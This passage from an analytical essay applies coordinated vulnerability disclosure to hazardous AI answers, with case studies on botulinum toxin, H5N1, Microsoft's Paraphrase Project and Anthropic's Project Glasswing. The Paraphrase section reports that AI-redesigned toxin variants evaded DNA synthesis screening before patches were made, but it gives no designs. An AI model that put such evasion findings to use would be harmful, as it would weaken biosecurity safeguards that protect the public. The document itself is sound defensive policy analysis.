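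Some biological protections could also be deployed without revealing the hazard. A laboratory can add a test to a panel it already runs, and a hospital can improve its ventilation without explaining why. A vaccination campaign cannot hide its purpose in this way, because people will reasonably ask what the vaccine is for. The holder could instead announce that the hazard exists and withhold the procedure until enough people had the vaccine. That gives the order V, F, P, D, X, A, which still satisfies eleven of the twelve preferences. But the warning and the procedure must be separable, and a full answer from an AI system may contain both.

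The preference for a public exploit (X) before attacks (A) does not apply well to biology. CERT/CC reasons that attackers have a greater advantage when nobody else has seen their exploit. But publishing a procedure for causing disease would equip many people who could not have worked it out themselves, so publishing it before an attack is no improvement. CERT/CC's model also assumes that all six events eventually happen, but for a pathogen the best outcome is that X and A never do.

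Even a fix can help attackers. Mosk cites evidence that releasing a patch, like disclosing a vulnerability, makes attacks more frequent in the short run. A government that suddenly bought large stocks of a vaccine against an obscure agent would likewise reveal what it feared. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples of this effect. When the Geneva protocols publicly repudiated biological weapons, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

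### What makes protection possible

Knowing the order of events in a well-handled case doesn't let the holder predict whether a protection can be built. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework for that prediction, which compares how much a publication would help attackers with how much it would help defenders.

On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider "counterfactual possession", meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves, learn it from one another, or read it in another researcher's publication. They think researchers should ignore this last possibility, because if everyone assumes someone else will publish, everyone publishes. They suggest asking instead what decision one would want the whole field to make.

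That is good advice for a body writing rules for every AI company. A single company can support such a rule, but it still has to plan for a competitor's model answering the same question.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. This depends on whether they would notice and understand it, and on how much else they would need. A publication might contain everything required for an attack, or it might leave years of laboratory work to do. Knowledge meant for either attackers or defenders can also help the other side. For example, the design of a detection system can show an attacker how to avoid detection.

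Defenders might likewise have found the knowledge themselves, or might be unable to apply it. Beyond that, Shevlane and Dafoe consider how many people would join the search for a solution, whether an effective solution is available, and how hard it would be to spread. Availability depends on these questions:

- Does the weakness lie in the fundamentals of the system, or would a superficial change remove it?
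- Can defenders detect the attack, and would detecting it be enough to stop or deter it?
- Is the attack so powerful that it would overwhelm any defence?

How hard a solution is to spread depends on whether one organisation can impose it or a large population has to act, and on how willing people are to adopt it. In terms of the four conditions, availability is about whether anyone could build protection against a hazard, while the difficulty of spreading that protection affects whether it is used once it exists.

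Shevlane and Dafoe treat publication as a choice of what to release, which can include the basic result, the details, the code, the data or a finished tool. Each helps different people. Researchers can also prepare defensive tools in advance and publish those. An AI company could likewise release the part of a hazardous answer that helps people build a detector and withhold the part that helps them build the hazard, if the two can be separated.

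### Software, viruses, locks and bombs

Shevlane and Dafoe apply the framework to several fields, and the case for openness is strongest in software. Vendors can often write a patch in weeks, and the patch fully resolves the flaw and reaches users over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers less protection.

That description somewhat overstates how well fixes work in software. Some fixes fail, and those that work can take a long time to install. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that large organisations can need more than six months to install a client-software patch on nine out of ten machines. Even in the field where coordinated disclosure began, a countermeasure can exist for half a year before it is deployed.

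Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine for HIV, and that when no vaccine is possible, publishing how to make a pathogen loses its main defensive benefit. Publication is easier to defend when researchers could develop a treatment in reasonable time. But antiviral drugs now control HIV in people who can get them, so a holder who looked only for a vaccine would wrongly conclude that the hazard had no countermeasure.

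Physical systems are often hard to protect because they are large and scattered. A drone can approach an oil facility from many directions and strike it at many points, so nobody can simply block its way. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness in locks that share a master key. He wrote that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys. An effective countermeasure therefore already existed, but building owners would have had to replace their locks by hand and give up the convenience of a master key. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility, though publishing such a flaw was ordinary practice in computer security, the field he came from.

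Nuclear engineering is the clearest case of a hazard with no adequate defence. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but not protect their own. They add that a country with nuclear weapons may deter an attack by threatening retaliation, but this is different from being able to defend against one.

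Even with nuclear weapons, only the explosion itself has no possible countermeasure. Lewis and colleagues note that only large, state-like actors could build these weapons even with perfect knowledge, because a bomb requires many other things. Controls on materials and equipment can therefore reduce the harm from that knowledge. Similarly, in biology, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous order. Before deciding that a hazard has no countermeasure, the holder should look for one at every step between reading the answer and causing the harm.

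### AI research and AI answers

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is less likely to improve security than publishing software flaws. They expect publishing AI research to harm security in a significant fraction of cases, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which a software update can't remove.

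Detecting AI output is a limited countermeasure. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and even a detector that works may be impractical. To catch fake voices on the telephone, a company might have to monitor private calls, pay for a lot of computing and accept that some real callers will be flagged as fake. In experiments with Grover, a disinformation model, once a detector had filtered out the fake articles it recognised, the rest were harder to catch unless the detector was retrained on many of them.

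This conclusion is about AI research, but an AI system's answers may be about any subject. An answer about a flaw in a web server has the favourable properties of software, since the operator can patch the server the same afternoon, while an answer about an untreatable pathogen has the less favourable properties of biology. Knowing that an AI system produced both answers does little to establish whether either has a countermeasure, so a company cannot apply one delay to all its system's answers. Shevlane and Dafoe allow their framework to be used on a single publication, and here it seems right to apply it to each answer separately.

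Since 2020, AI has changed how software flaws are found more visibly than how they are repaired. According to Lbath and colleagues, AI agents could find, confirm and patch real flaws without human intervention by October 2025. Within months, models with published weights could find and confirm flaws with comparable autonomy. Both attackers and defenders are therefore more likely to find a flaw on their own. Repair is the least measured of these tasks, although in principle the same agents make patches more available.

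The public records that Lbath and colleagues examined show a similar imbalance. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and researchers reported several times as many severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more. AI has so far given defenders more to fix, but the time from report to fix has not changed noticeably, and neither has the time from disclosure to attack. Patching may still get faster.

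Shevlane and Dafoe reassure readers that less capable attackers struggle to apply a paper published without code or practical tools. AI has probably weakened this reassurance too, because an assistant can explain technical writing and fill in missing steps, for defenders as well as attackers. AI seems to have had much less effect on the difficulty of changing social habits. A company that wants its staff to call back before transferring money still has to persuade each of them to do it.

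### The botulinum toxin papers

A medical journal once withheld a hazardous biological finding explicitly because no countermeasure was available. Botulinum toxin causes paralysis, and before 2013 scientists recognised seven types, A to G, with antitoxins against all of them. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health then found a bacterial strain in a case of infant botulism that produced type B toxin and a second toxin that seemed new. Existing antitoxins did not neutralise the second toxin in mice, so the team named it type H. Dover, Barash and colleagues (2014) reported in *Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene* that its gene differed substantially from the seven known ones.

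The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires researchers to deposit gene sequences in a public database. The California team consulted several US government agencies and asked to publish without depositing the sequence. The journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin against the new toxin, a reason Lewis and colleagues quote. This was an unusual compromise. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes US policy on fundamental research as a choice between open publication and classification, with nothing in between.

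The facts behind the condition for release were uncertain, though the condition itself sounded clear. The California team had already used the new strain to make an antitoxin that protected mice, so a specific countermeasure was evidently possible. In June 2015 a team from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported that existing antitoxins completely blocked the toxin in mice and in cultured nerve cells. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that one of them was licensed. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the older military antitoxin used in California had been less potent. The new toxin turned out to be a hybrid of types A and F, and her team argued that it should not be called H.

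On this evidence, the countermeasure the journal had been waiting for already existed. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the sequence in December 2014, about fourteen months after the first reports and six months before the CDC team's results appeared. Maslanka told CIDRAP that the FDA already knew of preliminary results showing that type A antitoxin worked, and an FDA analyst confirmed that the agency had consulted the CDC.

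The later finding needs a qualification. The review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise the standard toxins, depending on the antitoxin. An antitoxin that works completely in a laboratory test might therefore require a much larger dose in a patient, or run out sooner in an outbreak. Existing antitoxins would meet a release condition that "an antitoxin exists", but a condition that hospitals could treat a given number of patients from current stocks would have to be checked by calculation.

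Lewis and colleagues think secrecy may have increased the risk in this case because it limited how many groups could work on a treatment or check the original claim. The geneticist Paul Keim, a former chair of the US advisory board on biosecurity, praised the journal for warning of the danger while leaving out the sensitive detail. But he argued that other laboratories should have received the strain sooner and the sequence in confidence. Researchers eventually had to determine the sequence again. The delay did keep the sequence out of public databases for over a year, and it is impossible to say whether anyone would have misused it.

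This is only one case, and the danger was smaller than it first appeared, so it cannot show how a delay would work for a hazard as bad as the finders feared. It does show that someone must keep testing whether the condition for release has been met. If nobody outside the original team can examine the hazard, whoever is withholding the information can go on waiting for protection that already exists.

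In 2011, after two research groups had made the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible in laboratory experiments, the US advisory board recommended against publishing their papers. Supporters of publication argued that people monitoring wild strains needed to know which mutations to look for. Opponents feared that the same information would help someone create a dangerous strain. Lewis and colleagues observe that if nature counts as one of the "bad actors", less disclosure helps it. A rule that withheld such a finding until surveillance for those mutations was in place could be met only if somebody told the people doing the surveillance what the mutations were.

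### How long protection takes

CERT/CC's model describes the order of events, and CERT/CC suggests that it fits cases lasting from minutes to weeks. Biological countermeasures take much longer to develop, and their development times vary more.

| Protection | Time until it exists | Time until it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Often a few weeks | Sometimes more than six months to reach 90% of an enterprise's machines |
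| COVID-19 vaccine | Nearly eleven months from publication of the virus's genome | After another year, a little over half the world's people had received a dose |
| Vaccine under the 100 Days Mission | 100 days, as a target | Not part of the target |
| Ordinary new vaccine | Commonly ten years or more | Often several more years |

The COVID-19 vaccines are the most encouraging example of a countermeasure developed quickly. Scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and the United Kingdom authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The goal of the 100 Days Mission, which the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations promotes and the G7 countries have supported, is to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat, which nobody has yet done for a new pandemic.

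Better AI could shorten these times, but testing and manufacture took most of the eleven months needed for a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled their vaccine's sequence by 13 January, two days after the virus's genome was published. An AI system that instantly designed an equally good vaccine would have saved two days. AI might save more time by designing candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, or by helping factories prepare.

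Countermeasures are also harder to test when the hazard is secret. Pfizer and BioNTech gave more than 40,000 volunteers either their COVID-19 vaccine or a placebo, and compared the two groups after 170 volunteers had fallen ill to measure how well the vaccine worked. That comparison isn't possible for a pathogen that exists only in a withheld answer, because nobody is catching it. Developers would have to rely on animal studies and on safety tests in healthy people, as the FDA did when it approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat in 2018. "Fix ready" would then mean only that a vaccine probably works. A trial large enough to find rare side effects would also involve thousands of people, who would want to know what the vaccine was meant to protect them from.

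Eleven months is an optimistic estimate for a vaccine developed under embargo. In 2020, researchers worldwide were working on the same problem, with enormous public funding and no need for secrecy. A small group working privately on a threat that might never materialize would probably need years, during which others could reach the same finding. The 90-day window common for software would end before even the 100 Days Mission's target.

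### Defences that work against many hazards

Some protection does not depend on knowing the hazard in advance. Respirators, for example, work against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has described yet. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for such protection in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a report on preparing for a world in which many people could start a pandemic. He recommended delaying access to dangerous capabilities, detecting outbreaks early through genetic sequencing that can pick up unfamiliar threats, and defending people with good protective equipment and lighting that kills airborne germs.

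General defences such as respirators suit delayed release better than vaccines do, because manufacturers can develop them without being told what an AI system has discovered. One programme can also protect against many withheld answers, whereas specific countermeasures would need a separate project for each. Work on general defences can also begin before any of those answers exist.

Detection prevents little harm unless someone acts on the warning. If a vaccine takes 100 days and cases double every five days, cases grow about a millionfold before it is ready. (A real outbreak would slow down as people became immune or changed their behaviour.) Detecting the outbreak 25 days earlier means that the response begins with 32 times fewer cases. If protective equipment and cleaner air then stretch the doubling time to ten days, cases grow about a thousandfold over the same 100 days. General defences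 can make the vaccine useful where it would otherwise arrive after most people had been infected.

Whether countermeasures justify releasing an answer depends on how much risk remains. Suppose an answer has a harm estimate of 1 in 500 and the threshold for release is 1 in 10,000, so countermeasures must reduce the estimate by 95%. Assume for simplicity that the estimate falls in proportion to the harm prevented. If a defence reaches a share c of the people at risk and prevents a share e of the harm among them, 1 − ec of the original estimate remains. With both shares at 95%, almost 10% of the estimate remains, or about 1 in 5,100, which is still above the threshold, so the answer stays withheld.

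Three defences that each cut the risk by two thirds would leave 1/27 of it, reducing it to 1 in 13,500, which is below the threshold. This assumes that the defences fail independently. They may not, since a shortage of money or staff can weaken all of them together, and an attacker who knows about them can choose a hazard that avoids them.

The coverage a countermeasure needs depends on whether the threat is contagious. If each infected person would infect three others in an unprotected population, an outbreak shrinks once protection blocks more than two thirds of those infections. A vaccine that prevents 90% of transmission and reaches 80% of people blocks 72% of infections, which is enough if those people are evenly spread. Against a poison, the same effectiveness and coverage would leave 28% of the harm. A release condition that 80% of people be protected could therefore be reasonable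 for a contagious disease and much too weak for a toxin.

No single level of remaining risk is acceptable for every answer. Lewis and colleagues compare hazards by their worst plausible outcome. The worst outcome they imagine for the botulinum toxin is a new weapon of terror, and they think the balance may favour at least limited disclosure. For the mousepox finding, it is a vaccine-resistant smallpox that threatens civilisation, so arguments for disclosure have to meet a higher standard. They also advise caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. The acceptable risk should also depend on the answer's value. A risk that is tolerable for an answer leading to a cancer treatment may be too high for one that merely satisfies curiosity.

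Under this approach, general defences can justify release when the possible harm is limited and tests against similar hazards have shown how much the defences reduce it. For a hazard that could spread worldwide, the holder should normally also wait for protection specific to that hazard, or for good evidence that the general defences would stop an outbreak from growing. A stockpile of respirators is weak evidence, because people would have to start wearing them at the right time and keep wearing them for weeks.

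Average protection can also be misleading. A year after the first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised, more than half the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. A holder who released a hazardous answer because global coverage looked high enough could leave whole countries almost as exposed as if no vaccine existed.

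## Who is told during the delay

An embargo helps only if the holder of the information can warn defenders without also alerting attackers. A software flaw usually has a vendor to warn, but a pathogen such as smallpox has none. When the hazard is biological or chemical, the holder first has to work out who could usefully act on a warning.

| Hazard | Who could remove the weakness or protect people | Who could block a step on the way to harm |
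|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | The vendor | Companies that filter network traffic |
| Pathogen | Developers of vaccines, drugs and tests | DNA manufacturers; laboratories that watch for outbreaks |
| Toxin | Antitoxin makers and hospitals | DNA manufacturers, if the toxin is a protein |
| Chemical process | The operator, if the danger lies in one plant | Suppliers of ingredients; licensing and customs authorities |

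A company that controls a step toward harm is often more like a software vendor than a vaccine developer is. There are fewer such companies, and some can act quickly and quietly. For example, a DNA manufacturer can update its order-screening software overnight.

In chemistry, there are fewer people to tell during a delay who could fix the problem. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* describes a team that wondered whether an AI tool for designing medicines could design nerve agents instead. In under six hours, the tool produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including some known chemical weapons. The team made none of them and withheld the structures. David Relman of Stanford University says they simply told everyone about the result as a warning. It is hard to name a company that could have protected people from those molecules the way a vendor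 patches a software flaw. Suppliers could watch for suspicious orders, but they would need to know which ingredients matter, and sharing that list is itself dangerous.

### The Paraphrase Project

The fullest attempt so far to apply something like CVD to a biological finding began at Microsoft. Protein designers usually order the DNA that encodes their designs from a manufacturer, whose software checks the order for known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, used freely available AI tools to design thousands of variants of a well-known toxin. They worked only on computers. Two large manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to check the designs with their software, and according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* the variants went undetected.

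Horvitz wanted to use the result as a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, so he had to decide almost immediately who should see it. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then a US government biosecurity official, brought the paper to the workshop and advised Horvitz not to distribute it. The team instead showed it to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government.

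Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, joined the group and asked whom they could safely tell. They decided that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. That rule makes sense for specialists, because there is little benefit in keeping the work secret from someone who could quickly redo it, and that person may be able to help. It would be a poor rule for an answer from a widely available AI system, because every user could reproduce the answer in minutes and would therefore qualify.

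Horvitz also asked Microsoft's security executives how they handle zero-days. On their advice, the group organised itself like a computer emergency response team, which companies and governments set up to deal with newly found software flaws. In Microsoft's podcast about the project, Wittmann recalls that the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. Because a patch that catches variants of one toxin may miss variants of another, the team extended the test to 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins, mostly subject to export controls, and 10 came from viruses. WBHM reports more than 75,000 variants.

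Four DNA synthesis companies helped to test the software and develop the patches for the work later published in Science as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work before the patch went out to manufacturers around the world. In about July 2024 the team told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and the remedy at the same time. The consortium is an industry group that now has more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries.

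The patches worked well by the team's own measure. Before them, some screening tools caught almost none of the variants, while others did better. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the patched tools caught on average 97% of the variants that computer predictions marked as most likely to keep their function, and missed 3%. Nobody in the project made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that an experiment to find out might breach international treaties. The patches appear to have lasted so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) judged the updated software effective against the design tools in wide use, but expected it to become less effective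 as those tools improve.

### Telling everyone else

The team needed a week or two for the first patch and ten months for one it trusted enough to distribute. Wittmann estimated that deciding what to tell the public took a year and a half to nearly two years. Some of the experts the team consulted said nobody should ever share such information because the worst outcome was so bad, while others said nobody could build defences without it.

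In December 2024 the team posted a cautious preprint. The Tech reported that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, because the team was trying to keep the wrong people from reproducing it. To check a claim, a journal's reviewers need much of the same information that someone would need to misuse it.

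The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, decides who may see the withheld material. The team sorted that material into three tiers by how much it might help someone who meant harm. Applicants are expected to give a reason for wanting the data and to have the backing of a recognised institution, or a good explanation for lacking it. If IBBIS rejects an applicant, it gives its reasons, which the applicant can dispute. Horvitz endowed the arrangement so it could continue indefinitely. *Science*, which had never used tiered access, published the paper in October 2025. Tessa Alexanian, who leads technical work at IBBIS, points out that the paper restored a lot of information that the preprint had left out.

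The restriction on the data has no end date, and a better screening tool would not automatically lift it, so a member of the public without a qualifying reason faces something closer to refusal than to delay. The team did delay news of the flaw itself. It first told the companies that could write a patch, then their competitors, then the public, an order that someone who reports software flaws would recognise.

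The private stage was easier than it would be for most hazards. DNA manufacturers are few, they already belonged to a common body, and they could install the patch without alarming customers. Horvitz could also reach their chief executives and the White House by asking. Few people were probably trying to uncover the secret. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, told WBHM that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of people seriously trying to misuse DNA synthesis may be close to zero. Ten months of secrecy in those conditions is weak evidence that a finding would stay secret if a hostile state or criminals were looking for it.

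The project also protected people without developing antidotes to the 72 proteins. The defenders were the makers of screening software, and the biological hazard became manageable once the team treated it as a flaw in that software, which its makers could patch. Other holders may be able to do the same when most attackers must go through a step that somebody controls, which is not the case for a hazard that people can make from things already in their kitchens.

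### A standing group for DNA screening

An improvised response depends on who happens to know whom. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium is trying to make the process routine for DNA screening. It maintains a shared definition of which sequences should raise an alarm. In 2026 Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, reported that its members had already taken part in several coordinated responses, the Paraphrase Project among them. (They date the consortium's founding to 2024. Microsoft says that it split off from the manufacturers' consortium in 2025.)

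Alexanian and colleagues note that the most studied flaws in screening tools, unlike many in ordinary software, tend to affect several tools at once, because they arise from changes in biological understanding or from problems in public databases. Someone who finds a mistake in one company's web browser can often deal with that company alone. But if one screening tool misses something, rival tools may well miss it too, and the first company to announce its fix would point attackers towards the rest. Confidentiality therefore has to cover the whole industry, including competing firms.

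The consortium has drawn up data-sharing agreements based on standard cybersecurity practice. Because the terms are agreed in advance, someone who finds a flaw does not have to negotiate confidentiality while it remains unfixed. The consortium is also working to set up a standing group in which the organisations that test screening tools can coordinate with those that maintain them. Alexanian hopes for a system through which AI developers, before publishing a discovery, can tell the people who need to respond to it. That would be close to the private channel that delayed release needs, but it would cover only hazards that DNA screening can stop.

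### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

A laboratory without Horvitz's contacts might not know whom to call at all. A proposal from June 2024, called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, would give every finder the same first call. The researchers behind it interviewed 66 experts and adapted the roles of CVD:

- Finders discover that an AI system can do something dangerous. They may work for the developer, a contracted evaluator or a government, or independently.
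- A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, receives the reports, sorts them and passes on the ones that matter.
- Defenders act on them. They include government agencies responsible for particular risks, AI companies, and private firms such as DNA manufacturers.

In the proposal's cybersecurity scenario, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The government and the company then use the same ability to find flaws and fix them.

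The biological scenario is harder. Someone improves an open-source design tool in a way that gives a meaningful boost to pathogen design. Reports to the coordinator let governments follow progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures. But according to the proposal, defenders gain time only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a system that has it. Anyone can download an open-source tool, so defenders gain time only if attackers don't notice the improvement. Vaccines also take a long time to develop. In this scenario the reports seem more useful for starting work on general defences, such as better outbreak detection, than for keeping the capability secret until a specific vaccine is ready.

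A holder can report to an agency that a model is able to redesign toxins, without including any of the designs. For many purposes that is enough. A DNA manufacturer, for example, could commission its own tests. Some defenders need the answer itself, for instance to check whether existing antitoxins neutralise a new toxin. A holder could therefore send the general report widely and the answer only to those who cannot work without it.

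The proposal also covers a "defence gap", where nobody is clearly responsible for a risk. A coordinator can pass on a report about power stations because an agency is responsible for them. If no agency is responsible for the hazard in a report, the coordinator has only added one more person who knows about it. Under the proposal, the President or Congress would appoint lead agencies in advance, with the Department of Health and Human Services suggested as a key defender against biological weapons. The proposal built partly on reporting duties in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

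### When the defender is a government

Governments are an obvious choice to tell about a biological weapon because they buy vaccines, run disease surveillance and can order companies to act. But they also run intelligence services and armies. The same state can defend its own hospitals and attack another country's, so whoever holds the information cannot always sort recipients into defenders and attackers.

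Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report software flaws in their products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, as Mosk explains. Chinese rules also forbid researchers to publish details before a fix is available, or to share them with foreign organisations other than the vendor. On paper, this is a strict embargo that includes an official defender. But a foreign company whose customers fear Chinese espionage would see the report to the ministry as a leak. If a US company reported its AI model's most dangerous answers to the US government, the Chinese government would have the same suspicion.

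The Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the policy research organisation RAND, faced this problem when it wrote rules for its own publications. One expert it consulted warned that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even if the government promises to share it only with people who need to know. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed, therefore asks researchers to think about disclosure before they have anything to disclose. They answer ten questions when proposing a project and another sixteen within eight weeks of starting it, then answer both sets again at the end.

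The researchers also score the likelihood and severity of harm, each from 1 to 5, and use a grid to turn the two scores into a recommendation for the centre's leaders. For a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2, the recommendation is to publish the results without the method or the sensitive data. In difficult cases, the leaders can convene a panel of internal and external experts, but the leaders still make the final decision.

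The framework's warning about its own grid is justified, because probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can receive the same score even though the expected harm differs a hundredfold. This matters for the worst biological hazards, which have small probabilities and enormous consequences. The framework's early questions are more useful than the grid for choosing recipients. A team that has written down in advance who could exploit a finding and who could mitigate it does not have to work that out in the week the finding arrives. An AI company could do the same for classes of answers before its system produces one.

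### Giving defenders the whole system

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders the AI system that finds vulnerabilities, rather than passing them its findings one at a time. On 7 April 2026 it named twelve launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation. They could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

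Mosk's study, dated November 2026, estimates the effect of the early access. He compares the thirteen named firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from all its models. For each firm, he counts the flaws published every month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months before the launch and six after. He measures how much more the count changed at the firms with access than at the Chinese firms. This method removes lasting differences between the groups and anything that affected both equally. It assumes that, without Glasswing, disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate.

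Disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Vendors took no longer than before to fix the flaws that outsiders reported to them, though fixing may still be a bottleneck. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet disclosed.

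Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it too, so the doubling could have made things worse. Mosk finds no sign that it did. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterward, that share fell by about 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. He calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", because only thirteen firms had access.

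The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell by two thirds, apparently because the firms published more flaws rather than because attacks fell by that much. If attackers exploit two flaws out of a hundred, and defenders then publish another hundred that attackers never use, the share halves while the number of exploited flaws stays at two. Both before and after the launch, the thirteen firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The extra flaws seem to be ones that attackers had not been using. Fixing them may prevent later attacks, but six months of data cannot show that, and the counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

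The results also depend on the comparison group. Chinese firms publish far fewer flaws, under different rules, and exploitation of their products usually comes to light later. In the main comparison period, Mosk counted only eight of their flaws that attackers had exploited within three months, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. He therefore ran a second comparison with 26 large firms outside China, stopping in May 2026 because some of them may have gained access in June. In that comparison, disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the estimate is less certain. The share of flaws exploited within three months fell by about two thirds, but the fall in the share exploited within one month was not statistically significant. Anthropic had also given access at launch to more than 40 organisations it did not name. If any of the 26 firms were among them, the second comparison would understate the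 effect.

Mosk could see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them, so his results don't show how many hospitals and banks were actually safer. The study is still the best available evidence that selected defenders can use a head start productively and without an obvious surge in attacks. However, it covers only software, where the people with early access already owned the code that needed fixing.

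### Who gets left out

Anthropic chose the recipients, and all twelve launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Critics object that a private company decided whose software would become safer first. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control because it allocates a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, even though no government imposed it.

Four Comcast employees argue for public rules in an essay for Aspen Digital. They say no single company knows all the equipment that power grids, telephone networks and banks depend on, so a privately chosen list will miss whole sectors. A firm with early access can also gain an advantage over a competitor without it, and the excluded firm may never learn whether it was left out because of risk, relevance or personal connections. Their alternative, Responsible Advanced Access, would require public answers to five questions: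 who is eligible, what recipients must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates them, and who writes and enforces the rules. Comcast runs communications networks and would presumably qualify for early access, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, Anthropic replied that attackers will inevitably get comparable systems, and that controlled access gives defenders a head start. That head start depends on excluding some people, because releasing the system to everyone on the same day would give it to attackers too. Anthropic also loosened its rules so that partners could share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, under the usual disclosure norms. Critics answered that this spread the findings but didn't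 change who controlled the system.

Some of the benefit did reach outsiders, since a patch for a widely used operating system protects its users wherever they are. Mosk also found that after the launch, independent researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They seem to have moved to code where they were not competing with Mythos Preview. He cautions that part of the decline may continue an earlier trend.

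The need for a head start justifies telling only some recipients, but not choosing them by private, unexplained criteria, since a company can publish its criteria without revealing any flaws. The case for publishing them is even stronger for scientific answers, because their benefits spread less easily than a software update. If an AI company told three American drug makers about a new pathogen, people elsewhere would depend on those firms to make enough doses, and on governments to let the doses leave the country. But a public list of everyone who holds a dangerous answer would also show thieves where to look, so it is probably better to publish the criteria and let an independent auditor check the names.

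### The defenders nobody had listed

All these schemes assume that somebody can draw up a good list. The release of the SARS-CoV-2 genome in January 2020 is the hardest case for that assumption. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by 5 January and informed the authorities. China's National Health Commission had told laboratories not to publish such work without permission. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney working with Zhang, posted the genome online, where anyone could download it.

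Some of the people who used the virus's published genome sequence were obvious candidates for early warning. Two days after its release, the World Health Organization published a test protocol from a Berlin laboratory well known for its work on coronaviruses. Moderna was already collaborating with the US government on vaccines. BioNTech was a less obvious candidate because it was known mainly for experimental cancer treatments and had never brought a product to market. In late January, its chief executive, Uğur Şahin, decided to work on a vaccine after reading a journal article about the outbreak. The vaccine it developed with Pfizer was the first COVID-19 vaccine authorised in the United Kingdom.

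Somebody compiling a confidential list on 5 January could easily have left BioNTech off it. Nobody can say how many months of delay that would have caused, since the company might have joined later or another might have done equally well. But BioNTech did not need an invitation, or need anyone to decide beforehand that it was a defender.

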